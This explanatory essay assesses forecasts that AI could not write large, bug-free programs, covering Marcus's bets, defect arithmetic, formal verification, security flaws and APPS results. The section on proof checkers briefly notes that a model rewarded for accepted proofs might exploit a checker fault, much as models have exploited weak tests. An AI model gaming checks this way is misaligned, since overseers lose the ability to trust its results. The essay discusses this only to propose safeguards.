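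LeCun concluded that models producing one token at a time could not get long programs right without a major redesign. Without that exception, his forecast failed, because the networks inside these agents still work that way. But people can reasonably disagree about whether an agent that tests its own code is a major redesign, so his claim cannot be decided as worded. Mohammadi and colleagues forecast that AI would contribute only small programs or small adaptations. That forecast has failed, since 100,000 lines written from scratch are neither, though their reasoning explains fairly well which large programs came first.

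Whether the claim that models cannot write large, correct programs holds depends on the standard of correctness. If the standard is that professionals rely on the program every day, Dix's case, as he describes it, counts against the claim. If models must reliably pass a thorough set of hidden tests, the claim holds so far, because the best copies of gotree failed one of 2,001 tests and other programs in MirrorCode remain unsolved. Marcus's forecast used the strictest standard, no bugs at all. Gotree, at 16,000 lines, is longer than the length he named, but even the best copies have one known fault.

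## Could models write bug-free programs from a specification?

Marcus made his forecast about bug-free code as part of a $100,000 bet on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he offered Elon Musk in his open letter of May 2022. Musk had just said he expected AGI by 2029. AGI has no agreed definition, so Marcus listed five things he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029. The fourth was writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The others were following a film, answering questions about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form a computer can check. Musk would win if AI could do any three.

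### The offer to Musk

The stakes rose to $500,000 within days, as Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) recount in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Vivek Wadhwa, who writes about technology, matched the $100,000, and other supporters added the rest. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside an older wager on machine intelligence, but Musk never replied to the challenge.

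Nobody accepted the offer, so its wording was never negotiated. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do all three tasks, which made the offer harder to win. Matthew Barnett had already turned the five tasks into questions on Metaculus. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022) reported that forecasters there thought Musk's side would probably win. By those forecasts, anyone who put up $500,000 in Musk's place could expect to profit.

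### The bet with Brundage

On December 30, 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October, bet Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Brundage wins, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses. At those stakes, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning exceeds 20/22, or 91%. Marcus needs only a 9% chance, but the two men warn readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds.

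Marcus and Brundage's terms, set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, keep four of the five tasks from 2022 and leave the wording of the code task unchanged. They drop cooking because it depends on robots. The new tasks include mastering the basics of an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing books, screenplays and discoveries of Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel calibre. Brundage can still win if AI fails two tasks. If the code task is one of them, AI can fail only one other, so it would have to reach prize level in at least two of those three fields.

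A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide, with broad discretion. They will consider whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, for example with a million dollars of computing power and ten person-weeks of effort, so a task can count even if nobody has bothered to do it. Ten completely separate systems would not qualify, but some tailoring to each task is acceptable.

According to jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions*, Brundage said in 2025 that he expected something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, and said he would not be shocked if none were reliably solved. jessicata judged Marcus's prediction correct, but a reader replied that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably already pass the code task.

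### What the code clause requires

Under the clause, AI must "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines", either from a "natural language specification" or through "interactions with a non-expert user". According to a note in brackets, "gluing together code from existing libraries doesn't count". The judges would have to interpret almost every phrase.

The bet doesn't put a number on "reliably" for the code task. For the proof task, a footnote sets the standard at 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. If the judges applied the same standard to code, a system that wrote a flawless program 95% of the time would pass only about 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36).

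"Bug-free" could mean that a program does everything in the written request, or that it never does anything its user didn't want. Schleier-Smith (2025) prefers the second definition in *Vision*, a talk about software with zero bugs. He counts any mismatch with the user's expectations as a bug, whether the programmer or the product's designer caused it. By that definition, a program may have a bug wherever the request leaves something out.

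A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected in 2022 that people can't consistently write 10,000 bug-free lines of code from a specification either. The terms of the bet give some support for a milder standard. Marcus and Brundage describe four of their tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as requiring expert ability, and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient people. If the list follows that order, writing code is one of the two expert tasks, and few experts would claim to write bug-free programs that long.

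The required length is less of an obstacle. The reader who thought Opus 4.5 could pass pointed out that 10,000 lines is not a lot in some languages. A model can also pad a program with repetition, so a sensible judge would pick tasks that would take even a good programmer roughly 10,000 lines or more.

The choice of specification matters more. The clause covers a careful English document prepared by an expert, or a non-programmer's answers to the system's questions. It does not cover copying an existing program, so the gotree copy and Dix's million-line translation fall outside it, even though Epoch AI included tests for gotree that the model never saw. Carlini's C compiler comes closer, but its agents had extensive tests and could compare their output with GCC's.

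The note about gluing was presumably meant to exclude a short script that calls large existing packages. Nearly all modern programs use libraries, so a complete ban on them would disqualify human programmers too. The natural reading is that the system must write the 10,000 lines itself.

### The arithmetic of zero defects

Suppose that a programmer, human or model, leaves an average of d defects in every thousand lines, and that they fall at random. A 10,000-line program then has 10d defects on average, and the chance that it has none is

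P(no defects) = e^(−10d)

This chance reaches 95% only if 10d is at most 0.051, which means at most one defect in about 195,000 lines. The standard of 20 successes in 20 attempts is stricter, because even a 50% chance of meeting it requires at most one defect in about 289,000 lines.

People have achieved such rates, but only with extraordinary care. Schleier-Smith cites the space shuttle's flight software. The last three versions each had 420,000 lines and one known error, and the last 11 versions had 17 errors in total. He estimates that typical commercial software has roughly a thousand times as many bugs per line. Coverity, whose tool automatically checks code for certain kinds of fault, reported 0.59 defects per thousand lines in open-source projects in 2013.

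| Software | Defects per 1,000 lines | Chance of none in 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Typical commercial software, Schleier-Smith's rough estimate | 2.4 | 1 in 22 billion |
| Open-source projects, Coverity | 0.59 | 0.3% |
| Space shuttle, last 11 versions, assuming equal length | 0.004 | 96% |
| Space shuttle, last three versions | 0.002 | 98% |

These rates are only roughly comparable. They include only the errors that somebody found, and people looked much harder at the shuttle than at most commercial software. Schleier-Smith's figures are second-hand, and his employer sells reliability software. Each shuttle version also inherited code that engineers had been checking for years, whereas Marcus's clause concerns new programs. Even so, an ordinary professional team would almost certainly fail to meet the clause if "bug-free" meant no defects at all.

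The formula underestimates the chance of a bug-free program when defects cluster. If 95 of 100 programs have no defects and the other five have 20 each, the average is one defect per program. The formula then gives a 37% chance that a program is bug-free, but the actual chance is 95%. Failures of AI agents do cluster by task, as GPT-5's results in METR's tests showed. A system might therefore write familiar kinds of program reliably even if its average defect rate seemed far too high for that.

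Ordinary testing can't confirm rates this low. If a program passes n randomly chosen tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 3/n of such inputs. After 2,000 passes, it could still fail about once in every 670 uses, and it could also fail on an unusual input that the tests would hardly ever include.

### Forecasters and the milder readings

The Manifold question about "reasonably" bug-free code avoids most of this difficulty by comparing the program with a human's version. Its author will judge the result. The system may use libraries as often as programmers normally do, ask follow-up questions, run tests and submit more than once. It only has to handle small and medium projects that a typical programmer at a large technology company could do, such as a website, and doesn't have to succeed at a highly secure system. In July 2025 traders put the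 chance of success by the end of 2029 at 80%.

Metaculus forecasters were more confident, even though the Metaculus question kept the words "reliably" and "bug-free". In October 2024, Metaculus showed a 90% chance of success before 2030. By September 2025 the figure was 95%, as listed beside a related question, LordNPython's *When will a free and public AI be able to write working* (2023). These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the arithmetic above unless forecasters expected lenient judging or much help from formal proof.

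In January 2025, 54 of the same site's forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of beating Brundage, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. At that probability, Brundage's expected loss was about $16,000. The two forecasts are compatible, because the bet ends two years earlier and requires success in at least one of the three prize-level tasks. The forecasters also gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of Marcus's original five tasks before 2030, so they thought he would have lost to Musk.

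### Proof instead of testing

Marcus wrote in his letter to Musk that program verification might also eventually help produce correct programs, but that researchers would probably have to work out how to write verifiable code before Musk could win.

Formal verification means a machine-checked proof that a program satisfies a formal specification. Schleier-Smith demonstrated it with Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer writes the required properties beside the code. His example searched a list for a number. A similar one looks like this:

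```dafny
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
  ensures -1 <= i < a.Length
  ensures i >= 0 ==> a[i] == x
  ensures i == -1 ==>
    forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] != x
{
  i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != x
  {
    if a[i] == x { return; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
  i := -1;
}
```

The lines that begin with `ensures` are the specification. The result must be either a valid position where the number is x, or −1, which is allowed only if x does not occur anywhere. The invariants are loop invariants, which ChatGPT explained so well to Meyer. The second one is that x is not among the items the loop has already examined.

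Dafny checks the method in three steps.

1. It proves that the invariants are true before the loop starts, when i is 0 and the loop has examined nothing.
2. It proves that if they are true before one pass through the loop, they are still true after it.
3. It proves that whichever way the method ends, the invariants and the reason for stopping together imply every `ensures` line.

It also has to prove that the loop ends. The proof covers lists of every length and every possible x, which no set of tests could cover. When Schleier-Smith deliberately put a bug in his version, Dafny rejected it before the program could run.

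The method works on real software. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output does what the source program says. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it and other compilers with random programs and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). In about six years of processor time, they found no case where the verified part of CompCert produced wrong code, although they did find errors in its unverified parts.

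Formal verification was expensive. Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4* (2009) that it took some 20 person-years to verify the seL4 operating-system kernel, which had about 8,700 lines of C, slightly below Marcus's threshold. Few commercial projects could afford that. If models can write the proofs cheaply, Marcus's clause looks much less extreme, because a proof removes whole classes of defect instead of making them rarer.

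By 2025 models could write small bug-free programs from a specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for the language Rust), and 27% in Lean (a language for writing proofs that a computer can check). On an older set of Dafny programs, where models only had to write the proof, success had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

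Those tasks came with the formal specification, which a non-expert user could not supply. The VERINA benchmark, also from 2025, tested all three steps on 189 small problems in Lean. The best model wrote an adequate specification for about half of them and completed a proof for fewer than one in twenty. Dafny does much of the proving automatically, which is probably why models did much better with it.

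### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

The Lean results of 2025 soon understated what models could prove. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher.

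A month later the company Axiom Math announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company reported that dozens of agents directed by its staff finished the work in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

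A Lean proof is a kind of program, and Lean's kernel, the small component that makes the final check, rejects it if any step is invalid. These projects therefore show that models can produce enormous formal texts in which every step is valid. That counts against the argument from compounding errors, but Lean offers near-ideal conditions for fixing mistakes, because the kernel catches nearly all of them immediately and shows the agent where they are.

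The proofs also bear on the last of the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet, converting published proofs into checkable form. On September 2, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He gave no task-by-task reasons. He still treated the tasks as a test of AGI later that month, citing them in reply when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

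By December, "approximately zero" was no longer a reasonable estimate for the proof task. Nobody seems to have run the trial with 20 papers, but the judges are supposed to consider what is feasible, and the classification is much harder than a typical paper. That estimate is easier to defend for the code task, because programs differ from theorems in one important way.

### Proving the wrong thing

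A reader can understand the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute, and nobody needs to read the proof once a proof checker has accepted it. Most programs can't be specified in one line. The abstract specification of seL4 was nearly 5,000 lines long, more than half the length of the code. If it had defects at the rate Coverity measured in ordinary code, the chance of it having none would be about 5%. Specifications probably get more scrutiny than ordinary code, but somebody still has to get thousands of lines right without a proof.

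Verification is only as good as the specification, as Schleier-Smith puts it, and the `Find` method shows how a specification can go wrong. Without its third `ensures` line, a method that always returned −1 would pass. Even the complete version does not specify which position to return if x occurs twice. This code returns the first. A shopkeeper searching a list sorted by date for a customer's latest order would want the last, and would rightly call the result a bug even though the proof is correct.

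A model can translate the shopkeeper's English into formal conditions, but Dafny cannot check the translation because the English is not formal. The model could ask her what should happen with repeated orders, or show her examples and let her correct them. Part of the problem then becomes testing and conversation again, with the vagueness of ordinary requests.

Verified systems can also have bugs when the assumptions behind their proofs are false. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) reported 16 bugs in three verified systems for networks of computers. It traced them to false assumptions about things such as the specification, the verification tools and the unverified code around the proved parts. The study found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered.

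The checker can be wrong too. A developer recently exploited a fault in how Lean's kernel handled certain complicated data types to produce a fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. People who reviewed the proof could see that it was invalid. Lean also lets a file redefine the notation it uses, so a theorem may not mean what it appears to mean.

One bug of this kind does not make ordinary Lean proofs doubtful, since an honest mistake is unlikely to trigger it. The risk is greater when the proof comes from a model trained with a reward for every accepted proof, because the model might find and exploit a fault in the checker, much as models have exploited weak tests. Sensible precautions include comparing the proved statement with a trusted copy and checking the proof with several independently written kernels.

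Running several independent versions of a program is another old way to reduce failures. Schleier-Smith notes that separate teams wrote the most critical parts of the Airbus A320's control software for different processors. If three versions each failed independently on 1% of inputs, at least two would fail on only 0.03% of inputs. Models make extra versions easy to produce, but three programs by the same model may contain the same misinterpretation of the specification, and comparing their outputs would not reveal it.

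### Security flaws in generated code

Specifications and tests often miss security flaws. Suppose a login page builds a database query by pasting in whatever the user types as a name. The page works for ordinary names, but an attacker can type text that the database treats as a command and so read other people's records. Whoever asked for the page probably never mentioned this kind of attack, but users would still consider the flaw a bug.

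Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues looked for such flaws in Copilot's code in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021). They wrote 89 situations in which a well-known type of flaw could arise and had Copilot complete the code. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The situations were chosen to be risky, so this is not the rate of unsafe code across all Copilot's suggestions. The study also did not measure how often people would have made the same mistakes.

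Two user studies differed on how much AI assistants affected the security of people's code. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry and colleagues found that participants with an assistant based on Codex wrote less secure code than those without it and were more likely to think their code was secure. In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval and colleagues had students write a small C program, and those with an assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without one. The risk evidently depended on the task and on how people used the tool.

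Later benchmarks tested whole applications by attacking them. BaxBench (2025) asked models for the server side of 392 small web applications. OpenAI's o1, the best model at first, wrote 62% of them correctly. Across the models tested, attacks succeeded against about half of the correct programs. In December 2025, the SusVibes benchmark gave agents 200 feature requests from real projects. These were hard cases, because human programmers had introduced a vulnerability when they first handled each request. An agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the requests, but only 10.5% of its solutions were also secure. Hints about the likely vulnerability did not solve the problem.

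These models are well behind those of late 2026, so their exact rates are out of date. Code that works but isn't secure remains a concern for large AI-written programs such as the ETH2030 client. A single exploitable flaw in 10,000 lines is enough to fail Marcus's clause.

### Verdicts under each reading

The verdict on the code clause depends mainly on what counts as bug-free and on what the system receives as a specification.

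| Reading | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No defects of any kind, reliably, from English | Not yet due |
| A formal proof that a long program meets the conditions its user wanted, reliably | Not yet due |
| No more bugs than a human's version, from English | Not yet due |
| A long program that people use professionally, from any specification | Failed |

On the literal reading, evidence can confirm Marcus's forecast but not conclusively refute it. If testers in 2029 keep finding bugs in the best available system's programs, he will have been right, but if they find none, he can always reply that some remain.

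Requiring a proof is a stricter standard than Manifold's, but it is easier to check. The Lean projects leave little reason to think that length alone will stop models. But nobody has shown a system that repeatedly turns an ordinary person's request into a correct formal specification and a program of more than 10,000 lines that is proved to meet it.

The fairest standard is to compare models with human programmers, and Marcus is probably most likely to lose by that standard before 2029. The evidence is still indirect. Bug reports did not rise significantly at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, but people had reviewed that code. The patches that METR's maintainers rejected came from models that are now more than a year old.

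Cases like Dix's program have so far refuted only the loosest reading of Marcus's forecast, a popular impression that drops the requirement of an English specification. The forecast itself is undecided, and so is his bet with Brundage, which uses the same clause with an earlier deadline.

### A trial that would settle the clause

A fair trial could borrow its standard of reliability from the bet's own footnote and use 20 programs.

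1. People who are not programmers describe 20 new programs that they want for their work. Experienced engineers confirm that each needs more than 10,000 lines beyond the usual libraries and that no close equivalent is publicly available.
2. The same AI system builds all 20. It may ask the users questions, run tests and write proofs, but no programmer helps it.
3. Professional teams build some of the same programs from the same requests.
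4. Before anyone sees the results, the judges define a bug as behaviour that contradicts the request, the user's answers or an obvious requirement such as keeping passwords private.
5. Paid testers, who do not know who wrote each program, search all the programs for the same length of time.

The judges also need to know how good the testers are. They could plant known faults in copies of the programs and count how many the testers find. If the testers find 90% of the planted faults and no real ones in a program, that program may still contain a real fault, but the testers would have had only a 10% chance of missing a single fault that was as easy to find as the planted ones.

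If the system succeeded on all 20 programs, that would show with 95% confidence that its success rate is above 86%. Showing a rate above 95% with the same confidence would take 59 programs without a failure. If every program had bugs, the comparison with the professional teams would still settle the Manifold version.

Even if each program cost as much to build as Carlini's compiler, 20 would cost less than $400,000, within the million dollars of computing power that Marcus and Brundage suggest. They also suggest ten person-weeks of effort, which is two and a half working days per program, and the users would need much of that time to explain what they want.

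## How the dated forecasts fared and why they missed

Marcus's wagers are still open, but other skeptical forecasts also came with dates or odds, and some can now be checked. The most useful is a bet from 2022, because the losing side paid early and one of its members publicly explained what he had got wrong.

### A bet on seven milestones

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, replied by offering to bet up to $1,000 against that view. They listed seven milestones:

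1. a score above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects
2. a single training run that used more than 10^30 arithmetic operations or a billion dollars' worth of hardware
3. a score above 90% on MATH, a collection of school competition problems, without a calculator
4. a first-attempt score above 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark
5. a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO)
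6. a robot that could wash dishes and put them away reliably, at close to human speed
7. Tesla cars that drove themselves with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one of these happened by the deadline. LessWrong user Tomás B. took the bet with a deadline of January 1, 2026, at $500 each. Nathan Helm-Burger took a version with a deadline of January 1, 2030, staking $1,500 against their $500. At those odds, the pair needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even, and Barnett said he expected to lose the 2030 bet.

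The terms were riskier than they look, even for someone who doubted every item. Suppose each milestone independently has probability p of happening in time. Then the chance that at most one happens is

P = (1 − p)^7 + 7p(1 − p)^6

If each milestone has a 20% chance of being met, the forecaster has a 58% chance of winning, so an even bet is slightly favourable. At 25% per milestone, the chance of winning falls to 44%, and the bet loses money on average. The real calculation is more complicated because progress in different areas of AI tends to go together, but a forecaster who gave each milestone a one-in-four chance had little reason to offer even odds.

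Barnett lost confidence quickly. After Google's Minerva model scored above 50% on MATH in June 2022, he lowered his estimated chances of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, exactly the break-even point for each. In November he thought he would probably lose. He conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on December 23. Neither deadline had passed, and Barnett did not think he had formally lost. For instance, GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the milestone required more than 80% in each subject.

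The early payment probably cost them nothing. In July 2025 a Google model scored 35 of 42 points at the IMO, a gold-medal result, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Models had also passed 90% on MATH by then, although a strict judge might have asked whether the problems were in their training data. Neither milestone involved programming, so the lost bet does not show whether models reached the programming milestone.

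### Was the APPS milestone ever met?

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) presents 10,000 problems from Codeforces and similar sites, with 131,777 tests. The introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a string, suit programmers with a year or two of experience. Interview problems require more algorithmic thinking, and competition problems are at the level of the International Olympiad in Informatics and the leading student contests. The test set contains half of the problems, including 1,000 at competition level. Under the bet's terms, a model had one attempt at each problem, and its program had to pass every test for that problem.

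In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues tested four models on APPS, a collection of programming contest problems. All four scored 0% on the hardest tier, the competition problems, and the best of them, GPT-Neo, solved 3.9% of the introductory ones. Codex scored 0.02% on the competition problems the same year.

Even some of the successes were doubtful. One problem asks how many substrings of a string of digits are even numbers. A number is even if its last digit is, so an even digit in position i ends i even substrings, and a program can add up those positions. GPT-2's program instead built every substring and checked whether it was even. It passed all 18 tests, but for a string of 10,000 digits it would have to check about 50 million substrings, which might well have exceeded a real contest's time limit.

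Hendrycks and colleagues knew that some problems had only two or three tests, so they read the GPT-Neo programs that had passed on these problems. On problems with two tests, 8 of the 12 programs were wrong, and on problems with three, 1 of the 6 was wrong. They divided the eight wrong programs by all 886 two-test problems, got a figure below 1%, and concluded that the noise was small. But GPT-Neo had passed the tests on only about 56 of the 5,000 problems in the test set, so the nine wrong programs made up roughly a sixth of its apparent successes.

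Li and colleagues at DeepMind found a much bigger problem when they had a small version of AlphaCode write 10,000 programs for each APPS problem. They checked one program that had passed the tests for each of 50 apparently solved problems. Of these programs, 60% were wrong and another 10% were too slow. They published this before Barnett and Besiroglu offered their bet.

The published scores on the competition problems rose a long way but stopped well short of 80%.

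| Year | System | Competition problems solved on first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2021 | Codex | 0.02% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 with a method called CodeChain | 23.3% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o with a planning method | 34.8% |

The GPT-4 figure appears in a survey, *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025). The last figure comes from *Planning-Driven Programming* (2024) and tops a community leaderboard, Papers With Code 2's *Code Generation on APPS*. The paper used only 139 APPS problems of all levels, and the percentage matches 16 successes on 46 competition problems. With a sample that small, the result could be off by 14 points in either direction. *SEMAG* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 13% without any such method. The leaderboard's second entry, 33.3% for the 2022 system CodeRL, probably counts many attempts, because CodeRL solved only a little over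 2% of APPS on the first try.

Nobody seems to have published a result that met the milestone, probably because researchers lost interest in APPS before the strongest models arrived. GPT-4o, which holds the APPS record, was far weaker at contests than the reasoning models that followed it. *CodeElo* (2025) lists APPS as a benchmark that nobody updates and whose tests accept wrong programs. *BeSpec* (2026) still uses APPS, but it samples 300 problems and also scores them with more than 100 extra tests each. Most developers now report results on newer contest problems. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) compares six models on LiveCodeBench, where five scored above 80% on the first attempt and the best scored 90.7%. LiveCodeBench includes easier problems than the top tier of APPS, but the contest results of 2025 and 2026 leave little doubt that the best systems could score above 80% on that tier.

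It may be too late to prove that a model's APPS result qualifies, because Barnett and Besiroglu excluded any result from a model that had trained on the test problems, and APPS has been on the web since 2021.

### Prediction markets and an expert survey

A month after Hendrycks and colleagues released APPS, Metaculus posted the same kind of question without a deadline, *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021). In early 2025 its 139 forecasters had a median date of 2027, and half of their combined probability lay between 2025 and 2029. That median looks a year or two late at most, and it might be about right, since the question allows only one submission and the contest systems of 2025 and 2026 still needed several for the hardest problems.

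Forecasters missed in both directions on the introductory tier. In a Metaculus series on the best first-attempt score, the median forecast for one year was 42.5%, and the actual record was 54.5%. For an earlier year, the median was 11.9% and the result was 7.08%. Both results fell just inside the range that forecasters had given a 50% chance, which is respectable for groups of six or seven people.

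Questions about the length of programs were harder to resolve. In June 2023 LordNPython asked on Metaculus when a "free and public" AI would write working programs of at least 50,000 lines. The 38 forecasters predicted July 2026, but Metaculus annulled the question in June 2024, so their forecast was never scored. Carlini's agents wrote a longer program, a C compiler, a few months before the predicted date, but its cost and known faults make it debatable whether it would have qualified.

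Manifold's *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able* required an AI to write a whole "sophisticated" program of 2,000 lines without human help. Its creator, Logan Zoellner, who said he worked with language models every day, would supply a design document of up to 3,000 words. The program needed several user interfaces, a database and parallel processes. It also had to combine several cutting-edge AI models, at least one of which was less than 30 days old. The 30-day condition tests whether a system can use something that was not in its training data, which was a concern of the skeptics.

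In 2025, Zoellner reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could consistently write about 250 lines before making basic errors, and estimated that three more doublings would be enough. Another trader said he had already used a coding agent to produce projects of about 1,000 lines from one request. Before the deadline, traders put the chance of a yes at 12%.

By then, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, so 2,000 lines was probably no longer the main obstacle. Traders also had to consider the other conditions and the judge. Zoellner changed the details several times, at one point apparently lowering the requirement to 500 lines, and reserved the right to reject any prompt he thought somebody had refined through trial and error. The 12% is therefore a poor measure of how long a program traders thought a model could write.

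In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave at least an even chance that AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. That date has not passed, but the forecast conflicts with the view that code models would remain autocomplete. Agents can already build working websites, though security is likely to be the hard part when a site handles money. Expert opinion was also changing quickly. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

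### Barnett's account of his mistakes

Barnett reviewed each milestone and found that he had reasoned poorly about nearly all of them. He had judged MATH to be difficult partly because the best published score was 6.9%. That score came from a tuned version of GPT-2, a model far smaller than GPT-3, so it was weak evidence of what the best models of the day could do. He had also trusted descriptions of the problems as competition-level. He downloaded them only two days before he explained his change of mind, and found that many required just a standard formula. He later estimated the share at about 80%.

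Other mistakes were just as basic. Random guessing earns 25% on MMLU, not the 20% he had assumed. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every six months, and he would lose the computing milestone if that trend lasted another three and a half years. Most drivers cover well over 100,000 miles in their lifetime, so his standard for Tesla was lower than he had thought. He still thought he was right about the robot.

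Barnett's regret about APPS was that he had missed DeepMind's finding that wrong programs could pass its tests. He should have known about it, but it probably mattered less to his forecast than he thought. Suppose a model writes a correct program for a share p of the problems, and a wrong program passes with probability q. Its measured score is

s = p + (1 − p)q

If 1% of a model's programs are correct and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass the tests, the model scores about 2.5%, and 60% of its apparent successes are false. If 79% are correct and the tests are equally bad, it scores 79.3%. False passes can therefore make up most of a weak model's score but very little of a strong model's. A better model's wrong programs may be closer to correct and so pass more often, but the tests would have to be terrible to lift a mediocre model to 80%. The low starting score was the more misleading number,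 because it made a large improvement seem a long way off.

Earlier skeptics made three mistakes that are not in Barnett's list. Davis used the number of samples that one system, AlphaCode, needed to estimate how many longer programs would require, which was a poor guide to the models that replaced it. LeCun's formula for compounding errors did not account for running a program and repairing it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) shows how much this can matter, reporting that agents had completed some easy-to-check software tasks that would take people months or years. Finally, phrases such as "bug-free" or "in the near future" made forecasts hard to judge right or wrong, which also kept the forecasters from learning much when the technology changed.

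### Do these mistakes explain who missed?

Ajeya Cotra's forecast is a good test because she made few of these mistakes. She knew METR's tasks well, worked from measured trends and published ranges. In January 2026, she published a forecast for December on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She started from a 50% time horizon of about five hours, which would grow to somewhat less than 20 hours at a little under two doublings a year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

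Seven weeks later, when the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours, Cotra guessed that the true figure at the end of the year would exceed 100 hours. METR's November estimate of up to 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast, so her revision may have been less accurate than the original, although the November estimate comes from a new and harder set of tasks.

The growth rate was hard to forecast, and reading the test problems would not have revealed it. Starting from five hours, a doubling time of seven months gives about 16 hours after a year, while one of 3.6 months gives about 50. Both rates had some support in the data.

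Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 also tended to put milestones too late. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she scored ten predictions in August about games, mathematics, video and event planning, and judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecast, but nobody had yet reported an AI that could organise a wedding for 100 guests. She noted that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

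Her forecasts have not been consistently too cautious, though. She overestimated progress in 2025 on almost every benchmark she was asked about, while her much older forecast of transformative AI put it too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that forecast was right about scaling, but that its central date, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible.

Optimists made some of the same mistakes as skeptics. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 88%, and the actual best was 80.9%. But they underestimated progress on Cybench, a set of security challenges, expecting a best score of 62% when the top system reached 82%. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have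 combined annual revenue of $16 billion, about half the real figure.

Epoch AI found the SWE-bench miss puzzling and doubted that flawed questions had held scores down, since other analyses estimated an error rate of 5–10%. If OpenAI's later audit is right, however, a model that solved only the sound tasks could not have reached 88%. In that case, these forecasters made the reverse of Barnett's mistake by extrapolating a score without checking how high a score was possible.

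Company executives made the most visible overestimates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of software code by the end of 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected autonomous agents to join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk expected AI to become smarter than people. *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) noted in January that none of this had happened. Early in 2026, Claude Code accounted for about 4% of commits on GitHub. Other tools wrote code too, but Amodei's figure was far too high for the world as a whole. Altman's and Musk's predictions, like many skeptical forecasts, lacked a test that both sides would accept.

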